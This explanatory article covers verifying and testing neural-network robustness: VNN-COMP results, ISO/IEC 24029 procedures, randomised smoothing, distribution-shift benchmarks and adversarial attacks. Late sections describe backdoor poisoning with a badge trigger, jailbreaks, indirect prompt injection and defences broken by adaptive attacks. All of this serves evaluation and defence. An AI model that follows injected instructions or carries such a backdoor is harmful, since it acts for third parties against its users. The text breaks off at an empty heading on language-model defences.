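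Because every input has a physical meaning, engineers can state properties that cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of small changes to one example. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Katz and colleagues proposed ten such properties in 2017, when they introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 verification tasks.

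The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Much of this success depends on branching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deliberately simple tool that computed bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. The task has since reached commercial software. MathWorks offers MATLAB users a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

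Each of the 47 counterexamples is a situation in which one network's advice breaks a rule, not a predicted collision. Whether the aircraft would collide depends on the advice that follows. For the same reason, the 139 proofs don't show that the aircraft will stay apart. Proving that they will would require reasoning about many steps in a row, with a model of how both aircraft move.

### The verification competitions

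VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 points for a wrong one. The time limits for a set of tasks generally total at most six hours.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The tasks were grouped into 16 regular sets, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended sets. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won, as it had every year since 2021. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks.

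That rate of 95% is flattering, because 1,080 of the tasks involved very small sentence classifiers and the winner settled them all. Its results on individual sets vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per task | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
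| CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | up to 6 hours for the whole set | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was among the easiest to verify. Some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the calculation fixed. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of progress unless we also know how large a disturbance the proof covers. Task selection matters too, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets had removed the images that a basic method could already verify.

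The 2026 round had 13 tools, 24 regular sets and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 regular tasks. On CIFAR-100 it settled 160 of 200, up from 129, although the random choice of images makes the two years only roughly comparable. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks with no recorded wrong answer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write the program. Vibecheck finished far ahead of several tools that research groups had developed for years.

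### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds for each image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst scores those bounds allow. The network learns both to classify the images and to have tight bounds. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images instead of bounds, gives no proof by itself. MTL-IBP, a current method, combines adversarial training with certified training based on interval bounds.

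Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
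| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Networks trained without this constraint classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a network that must provably resist changes of 8/255 gets more than four in ten wrong. A change of that size is about 3% of a pixel's range, which many people would not notice.

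The undecided cases also make networks hard to compare. The first network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and another 6.58% of cases are undecided, so the true share of images on which it is robust lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network has a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but 14.33% of its cases are undecided, so its true share could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, although a buyer who saw only the certified accuracies would choose the first.

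### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the weights, so it works for networks too large for a verifier. A program adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network alone.

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

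R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, p_B is the probability of the next most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R measures the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values.

Take σ = 0.5 and two classes, with p_A = 0.99 and therefore p_B = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326,

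R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof shows that the worst case is a flat boundary between the classes. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the original input is 2.326 standard deviations away, or 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. Moving the input by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the same side.

The program estimates p_A from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. The warehouse vehicle has half a second to process an image and brake, which is little time for thousands of runs of its network.

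A radius of 1.16 also covers only slight changes across a whole image. A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels has 921,600 values. If a disturbance changes all of them equally, the radius allows each to change by only 1.16/√921,600 ≈ 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of one brightness level. A failed lamp changes the image far more. Smoothing gives more useful protection against an attacker who can alter only a small part of the image, or in tasks with few input values.

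### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

The standard gives developers a common way to state what they have proved. They have to describe the domain, the standard's term for the set of possible inputs, using clearly defined attributes, and they should set limits for each attribute. For the vehicle, the attributes would include the light level, the dust on the lens and the distance to the person. The network's training data should represent the inputs it will receive in use.

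Developers then choose the kind of property to prove:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. It suits networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle.
- **Relevance** concerns which inputs influence the output most, for example whether a network recognises a car by its wheels. Experts can disagree about this, so the standard recommends settling in advance how to resolve conflicts, for instance by a vote.
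- **Reachability** concerns what a system can bring about over many steps. A collision-avoidance network should never lead to a collision, given a model of its surroundings.

A stability claim must specify the inputs and outputs it covers and hold for the whole domain, not only for a set of examples. This is difficult for image networks because most proofs about them are local, covering only small changes around one stored image. A developer who proves stability around 1,000 images of workers has covered 1,000 small domains, not all the images the network could receive in a warehouse aisle. ISO/IEC acknowledges that global properties are harder to define when single inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

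Developers who compare two networks must use the same task, domain and objective. Otherwise, a supplier could advertise a higher certified accuracy than a competitor by proving robustness to smaller changes.

### When the property is the wrong one

A proof can be correct and still have little to do with the risk. In one VNN-COMP set, the task is to prove that a network still recognises objects in a room when the camera moves. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than any real robot shakes.

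Developers can cover more realistic changes by describing them with fewer numbers. Dimming, for instance, multiplies the brightness of every pixel by roughly the same factor. A developer could seek a proof for all factors between 1 and 1/6, which would correspond to a fall from 300 to 50 lux. The brightest and darkest images differ greatly, but only one number varies between them, so the set is simple enough to split into small pieces. For more complicated changes, researchers attach a second network that generates the altered images and verify the two together. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 72 tasks of this kind, in which the second network slanted handwritten digits. Such a proof covers exactly the images that the generator can produce, but the verifier cannot determine whether these resemble the real disturbance. In dim light, for example, a real camera also lengthens its exposure and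 adds grain, and a single brightness factor describes neither effect.

Stability alone is also not enough, because a network that always reports "no person" is perfectly stable. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it requires labelled images and is an average over a test set. Even with rigorous proofs, the claim that the vehicle detects people in 99.9% of encounters would therefore still depend on how well the stored images represent the people it encounters.

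### Differences in arithmetic

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. With the usual rounding, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give results that differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order from the computer that ran the verifier, and so produce a slightly different output.

In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with a strict check and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance slightly changes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. For 2026 the organisers fixed one software environment as the reference and allowed no tolerance in the inputs.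 This makes the results repeatable, but they concede that it cannot settle borderline cases for all machines.

Most users can guard against rounding errors by requiring a margin. A lower bound of 0.6 will still be positive after rounding errors of a millionth, but a bound of 0.0000001 may not be. A larger change to the system, such as storing the weights with 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory, produces a different network that needs a new proof.

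### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples because they look just like correct proofs. In most VNN-COMP tasks the organisers don't know the right answer, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Their counts of wrong answers also include claimed counterexamples that failed when checked.

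In 2025, 62 answers were wrong under the strict check and 495 under the tolerant one. SobolBox gave 55 and 437 of these. It relies on sampling, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they were never meant as proofs. The other wrong answers are more worrying. In one set of 50 tasks, the designers had hidden a counterexample in each. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It still received the top score for this set under the strict check, but 0 under the tolerant one.

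In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one wrong answer, nnenum gave 58 and NeuralSAT gave 94. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. A buyer who receives a proof should therefore ask which verifier produced it and whether a second one agrees. It would be better if verifiers wrote out each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Some can already do this, and Kaulen and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

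### How far the methods reach towards language models

Large language models are transformers with billions to trillions of parameters. VNN-COMP has one set of benchmarks devoted to vision transformers. Its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because their designers simplified them to make verification possible. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, the best verifier in 2025 failed to solve 75 of the 200 tasks, which allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. Other sets include larger networks with transformer components, but these networks have only four or five inputs.

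Besides size, self-attention makes transformers hard to verify. It multiplies values from different parts of the input by one another, and bounds on products loosen quickly. ISO/IEC calls self-attention layers the hardest part of a transformer to verify. In 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT published ZonoGPT, a method aimed at GPT-style language models, but the competition's sets don't yet include a full language model.

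Stating the property is just as hard, because a requirement like "gives no harmful medical advice" is not a formula the way "stays above 0" is. A language model also produces its reply one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a whole reply has to cover many steps.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show what verification can do now. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. A network with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers reword each sentence in many ways without changing its meaning, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and have the verifier prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. They suggest using these verified networks as filters in front of larger models. But the proof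 covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording of the question may fall outside the box.

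## Statistical tests under changed conditions

In a statistical test, testers run a system on a sample of inputs rather than trying to cover every input. They count how often the system is right and infer how often it would be right on other inputs of the same kind. They need only the outputs, so they can test networks far too large for a verifier, including language models. But the result depends on how many inputs they sampled and where those inputs came from.

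### The procedure in ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3, the companion to the standard on formal verification, describes how to run such tests on neural networks. It is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026, which brought it to stage 40.60 of the approval process, and ISO's catalogue still lists it there as under development. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Developers describe the operating domain by attributes such as light level and distance, and give the range of each.
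2. They list the disturbances that the system should withstand and how strong each can be, with reasons. Early on, they work from the domain downwards, for example by splitting driving conditions into weather, light and road surface. Later, failures in real data add disturbances that nobody had thought of.
3. They set a threshold for each test and justify it in writing.
4. They test each disturbance alone where possible, and then meaningful combinations. The content of the test data should be independent of the training data.
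5. Once the system is in use, they regularly collect new data and repeat the test with the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, they test it on both old and new data.

Developers who start without a threshold may set one during design from a baseline measurement. This is practical because nobody knows in advance what a new detector can do, but a threshold based on the harm a miss would cause is easier to defend.

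Step 4 can't cover every combination of disturbances. Five disturbances, each absent or present at one of five severities, give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, which at 2,000 images each would take more than 15 million images. Developers have to choose which combinations to test, and the choice matters because results for single disturbances don't predict results for the combination. At 50 lux, a worker may stand out from the shelves just enough for the network to detect, and dust on the lens may remove the remaining contrast.

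The ISO/IEC draft separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Speech recorded with a poor microphone is inside the domain, and so are rare words, such as English technical terms that have become part of German. Austrian German is outside, and so is speech with a different mix of speakers. If the developers assumed equal numbers of men and women, a setting where 80% of the speakers are men is a different domain, even though it contains no new kinds of voice.

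The boundary determines which failures count against the robustness claim. Failures on noisy German recordings count, but failures on Austrian speakers don't, though the system may need to notice such speech and hand over to a person. A supplier who draws the boundary after the test can exclude any failure, so the boundary has to be drawn first, in step 1.

### The warehouse vehicle in dim light

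Suppose testers show the vehicle's network 2,000 images of workers at 300 lux and 2,000 at 50 lux. The network detects the worker in 1,900 of the bright images (95%) and 1,760 of the dim ones (88%). Before the test, the team set an acceptance criterion of at least 87% detection in dim light.

Another 2,000 dim images would give a slightly different percentage. The usual 95% interval for a measured rate p from n images is

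p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/2,000) ≈ 0.88 ± 0.014,

or about 86.6% to 89.4%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The estimate passes the criterion and the lower bound fails it.

The rule in the ISO/IEC draft compares the measured result with the threshold, which would favour the supplier here. For a safety function, it is better to compare the lower bound with the threshold. A network that truly detects only 86% of workers in dim light has about a one in ten chance of scoring 87% or more on 2,000 images, but less than a one in a thousand chance of getting a lower bound above 87%. The stricter rule also rejects some networks that are good enough, but a larger test reduces this problem. If the measured rate stays at 88%, about 4,060 images would raise the lower bound to 87%. The team should fix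 that number in advance, because adding images in small batches and stopping at the first pass makes it more likely that a network that isn't good enough will pass by luck.

The formula assumes independent images. If the 2,000 images are 20 frames from each of 100 video clips, and results within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, the images provide only as much information as 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 190 independent images. The interval then runs from about 83.4% to 92.6%, so we can conclude very little from the test.

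These are rates per image, while the vehicle's robustness claim requires detection in 99.9% of encounters. The camera takes several images of a person before the vehicle comes within 4 metres, but a worker in dark clothes who is hard to see in one image is also hard to see in the next. Testers therefore have to count encounters, because calculating the chance of missing someone in four images in a row as 0.12⁴ ≈ 0.02% would assume that misses are independent. To support 99.9% with 95% confidence, they need about 3,000 encounters without a miss, because a network that detects people in exactly 99.9% of encounters would miss no one in 3,000 only about 5% of the time.

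### ImageNet-C

Comparing many models requires a shared set of disturbances. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by using software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each. For each kind, they add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early image network. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

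ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7, meaning that it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean photographs it made 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its accuracy had improved more than its robustness.

Scores are far better now. Meta's 7-billion-parameter vision model, described in *DINOv3* (2025), scores 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's error rate on clean photographs is 11.6%, or 27% of AlexNet's, so its advantage over AlexNet grows under corruption, whereas ResNet-50's shrank. Progress is uneven, though. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives CLIP, an older model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, an average accuracy of 25.7% on ImageNet-C. CLIP's accuracy is 55.0% when only the brightness changes and 13.0% under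 Gaussian noise. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit and found them generally not robust.

A benchmark can also be too harsh. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level because it often hides the object, and a model can't fairly be penalized for missing an object that isn't visible. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes every corruption is completely unexpected. The warehouse camera would record the same dim aisle for hours, so its makers could prepare for it.

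### WILDS

Fog that a program paints over a photograph is a poor substitute for a change of hospital or country. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, therefore collected ten datasets in which the shift is real. Five of them show the range:

| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
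| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads (GlobalWheat) | New regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Naming land use from satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Spotting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst-off demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The iWildCam score is the macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

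A fair comparison must separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data. The wheat detector was trained on images of European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, even a detector trained on them would do worse there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second detector on a mixture that included North American images and tested both on the same images, so the 13.7-point gap between them is due to the shift. The Camelyon17 figures compare different hospitals, so part of the gap there may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder.

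WILDS also can't show how often a change of location lowers a model's performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a large drop. For example, they left out a dataset of street scenes from different locations.

Networks trained in the ordinary way still lose accuracy on data from new places. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard network reached about 97% on Camelyon17's training hospitals, but 78.7% on one new hospital and 67.3% on another. Newer methods do better on other tasks. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), which adapts a pretrained model with a few images from each new place, reached 39.2 on iWildCam and 46.5% in FMoW's worst region, where a rival method scored higher. Both scores are below those that weaker networks achieved in 2020 without the shift.

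### Language models with noisy inputs

Testers can also use a program to alter text. The ISO/IEC draft takes its examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. The program swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. If it adds a cheerful phrase to a review, the model's confidence that the review is positive should not fall. Nobody has to label the right answers for these tests.

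The same idea works for a chatbot that receives one question in ten wordings, but its replies will differ in wording even when they agree. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and the judge makes errors too. The disturbance can also change the question itself. For example, swapping two letters turns "united" into "untied", and a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. Standards for this kind of testing are at an early stage. ISO lists a project on the quality of prompt-based text systems at stage 20.00, well behind the draft on statistical tests.

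*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the ImageNet-C formula to language models that accept images, but divides by the errors of a different reference model. On MMBench, a set of general questions about images, the best model made 56% to 71% as many errors as the reference model, depending on the kind of disturbance. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, all models made 85% to 102% as many errors. The reference model answers only 31.2% of those questions correctly even with clean images, so it has little accuracy to lose when the images are disturbed. These percentages cannot be compared with DINOv3's 19.6, because the reference model and the task both differ.

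Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness in vision-language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison over seven benchmarks that found only a weak correlation between the two. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found across 13 models that mild corruption can raise accuracy while the answers become less stable. If noise turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, accuracy rises by half a percentage point. The model would then pass any test that only limits the drop in accuracy, even though 65 of its answers have changed.

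### What improves the results

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples, such as darkened photographs. It works best when the alterations resemble the real disturbance. Koh and colleagues cite research in which training on artificially blurred photographs improved results on naturally blurry ones. The benefit often doesn't extend to other disturbances. In earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich review, training on one type of blur was not enough for other types, and training on several could slightly lower performance. When researchers later gave WILDS models additional unlabelled data, many methods for using it did no better than ordinary training. The only clear successes were on tumours and satellite images, and they relied heavily on augmentation.

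In broader pretraining, a model first learns from a large and varied collection of data, and developers then adapt it to their task. The evidence for this approach is stronger, at least for everyday photographs. Besides its ImageNet-C score, *DINOv3* reports a test in which its developers kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a small object detector on top. This detector scored 65.6 on ordinary photographs, compared with 65.3 for a strong competitor. On images of the same kinds of object under six kinds of shift, it scored 66.4 to the competitor's 64.0, so its lead was larger under shift. The competitor differs in size and training method as well as in data, so broader data may not explain the whole lead.

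Pretraining helps less when the task is far from everyday photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP performed poorly on iWildCam and FMoW until it was trained further on them. On medical images, *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3 beat a specialised medical model on one set of chest x-rays, but that larger versions of DINOv3 were not consistently better.

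Developers can also train for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO, which Koh and colleagues tested, minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst. On CivilComments it raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the overall average of 92.2%. It didn't help on the other datasets, and on iWildCam it lowered the score from 31.0 to 23.9. This is probably because it can protect only groups in the training data, so focusing on the hardest of three known hospitals doesn't prepare a network for a fourth.

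### Variation between runs

A developer who trains the same design twice on the same data gets two different networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) reported 186 experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models. They trained each model 100 times, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices.

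A small image classifier averaged 91.2% after 200 passes through its training data, with a gap of 1.2 points between its best and worst runs. After only 10 passes, the gap was 11 points. Some runs were unusually bad, meaning that they fell outside the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. A bell curve would produce about 0.35 such runs per 100, but image classifiers averaged 1.0 and forecasting models 2.83. Better average performance was not associated with smaller variation among the image classifiers, and was only moderately associated with it among the forecasting models. Larger models did not consistently vary less between runs.

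Coakley and Gundersen used undisturbed test data, so their figures may understate the problem for robustness. Results from Koh and colleagues suggest that they do. The standard deviation between runs of their comment classifier was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for the worst-off group's accuracy.

A test of a vehicle's network in dim light applies only to the weights tested, so a retrained network needs a new test even if nobody changed the design. Suppose that the team trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the best dim-light score. That score is probably too high because the network was selected partly by luck, so the team needs to test it again on fresh images. A new method may also look better than an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to training settings raised WILDS scores by a relatively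 large margin, mainly on FMoW.

### What a good score can hide

The 88% for dim light could be an average over 1,800 upright workers, of whom the network finds 90%, and 200 crouching workers, of whom it finds 70%. Testers could not tell from the average alone that the network does worse on crouching workers. *Proposal2Adapter* reports an accuracy on FMoW of 59.0% overall and 46.5% in the worst region. Testers can report results for each group separately, but results for small groups are imprecise. The interval for the 200 crouching workers runs from about 64% to 76%. To match the precision of the overall figure, testers would have to deliberately collect about 4,000 images of people crouching.

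A sample can also be unrepresentative in ways that no formula detects. For example, volunteers who know they are taking part in a test tend to stand upright and face the camera, while workers looking for a dropped label do neither.

Benchmark leakage occurs when test data end up in the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on ImageNet-C and to state clearly if they trained on its corruptions. Compliance is hard to check for a model trained on billions of web images, which may include copies of public test sets. Leakage can also happen gradually when many teams choose their designs by the same public score. Private photographs from the warehouse avoid both problems as long as the team doesn't keep reusing them to choose between networks.

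Disturbances that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with. Tests that cover dim light and dust provide no evidence about a wet floor that reflects the lamps. Good results on one list may not carry over to another, since models that withstand artificial corruptions can still fail on a new dataset, as Koh and colleagues point out. Developers can extend the list as failures come in, and a runtime monitor may catch some unfamiliar images. Random samples are also unlikely to contain the worst input, which an attacker would search for.

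## Tests by deliberate attack

Testers who attack a system search for inputs that make it fail, instead of waiting for a random sample to contain one. For example, suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and reports a person if the total is above 0. Noise that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.03 at random mostly cancels out, so it typically moves the total by 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each 0.03 change so that all of them lower the total, which then falls by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3, or 100 times the typical effect of the noise.

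### What the attacker knows and can do

A threat model has to leave some attackers out, because an attacker who can rewrite a network's weights will always succeed. For the warehouse vehicle, a reasonable threat model might include a worker who wears a printed pattern and exclude an engineer with access to the software, whom the company has to stop by other means.

The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for threat models. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers often assume it to find the worst case.

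The report also classifies attacks by what the attacker can control (such as the training data, the source code or the inputs in use) and by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Four kinds of attack matter most here:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | A printed jacket hides its wearer from the vehicle |
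| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Someone adds training images in which people with a certain badge have the label "no person" |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | An outsider works out whether a worker's photographs were in the training set |
| Misuse | Gets round the limits that a developer has placed on a generative model | A user obtains help with a cyberattack from a chatbot whose developer forbids it |

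The badge is an example of backdoor poisoning, which requires the attacker to control both the training data and some later inputs. The backdoor is hard to find with ordinary tests because the network works normally until somebody wears the badge. Poisoning is older than modern neural networks. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006 on software that detects computer worms and in 2008 on spam filters.

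Some attacks make a system slow or unavailable instead of wrong. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that take unusually long to process. If the vehicle's reaction time rose from half a second to two seconds, it would travel 3 metres further at top speed before braking, even if the network's output was correct.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are easily confused attacks on language models, but they have different attackers. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party targets the user by placing hostile text in a document or web page, and the model follows that text as if it were the user's instruction. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy, because the attacker can request almost anything the model is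 able to do.

Cryptographers can often prove that an attack is infeasible under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable security proofs. Some defences have certified bounds, which cover small, precisely defined changes, but developers mostly adopt the others because they appear to work.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

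min_θ  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and θ the weights of the network f_θ. The loss L is large when the network's answer is far from the label. The attacker picks the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible. E is the average over the training data, and the developer picks the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

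For the detector with 10,000 weights, the maximum can be calculated exactly. The worst change lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.03 × 100 = 3. Training therefore favours a detector that relies on a few strongly informative pixels over one that adds up weak evidence from thousands.

A deep network has no such formula, so the training program approximates the worst change in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so with 10 steps per update, a one-day training run takes about eleven days. The trained network is also usually less accurate on ordinary images, consistent with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues derived.

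Developers can avoid most of this computation by preparing the attacked images once, before training. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training against a fixed set of attacks fails as soon as an attacker tries something else. Developers have to update the attacks as the network changes, and even then the training protects only against the kind of attack it used. For example, training a network to resist faint changes across the whole image does not specifically prepare it for patterned jackets.

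### Why many image defences failed

In the 2010s researchers published many image-classifier defences that needed less computation. These often had impressive test results, but other researchers broke most of those they examined. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 they and Athalye examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless to an attacker, and attacks adapted to these defences broke six completely and one partly.

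An attacker uses a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to search in. The harmful images still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them in another way. A developer who tests the defence only with the standard attack is therefore measuring a weakness of that attack.

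Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make it harder to overestimate a defence's robustness. It combines several white-box and black-box attacks, so a defence that disables one is unlikely to disable all of them. It also needs no tuning, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. When researchers ran it on published defences, almost all proved less robust than reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models and excludes some types of defence that only obstruct gradients. Because developers might design defences specifically against AutoAttack, the leaderboard's organisers also invite attacks adapted to individual models.

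In an older copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table, which Carlini reproduces on his website, the leading network correctly classified 93.27% of ordinary photographs and 71.07% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network's developers had added 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under attack to 74%.

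These percentages are upper limits, because AutoAttack may have missed a harmful change. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and the network trained with MTL-IBP reached 35.49% for changes of the same size. That figure comes from a different network, so the gap between it and the AutoAttack results doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses.

### Twelve defences for language models

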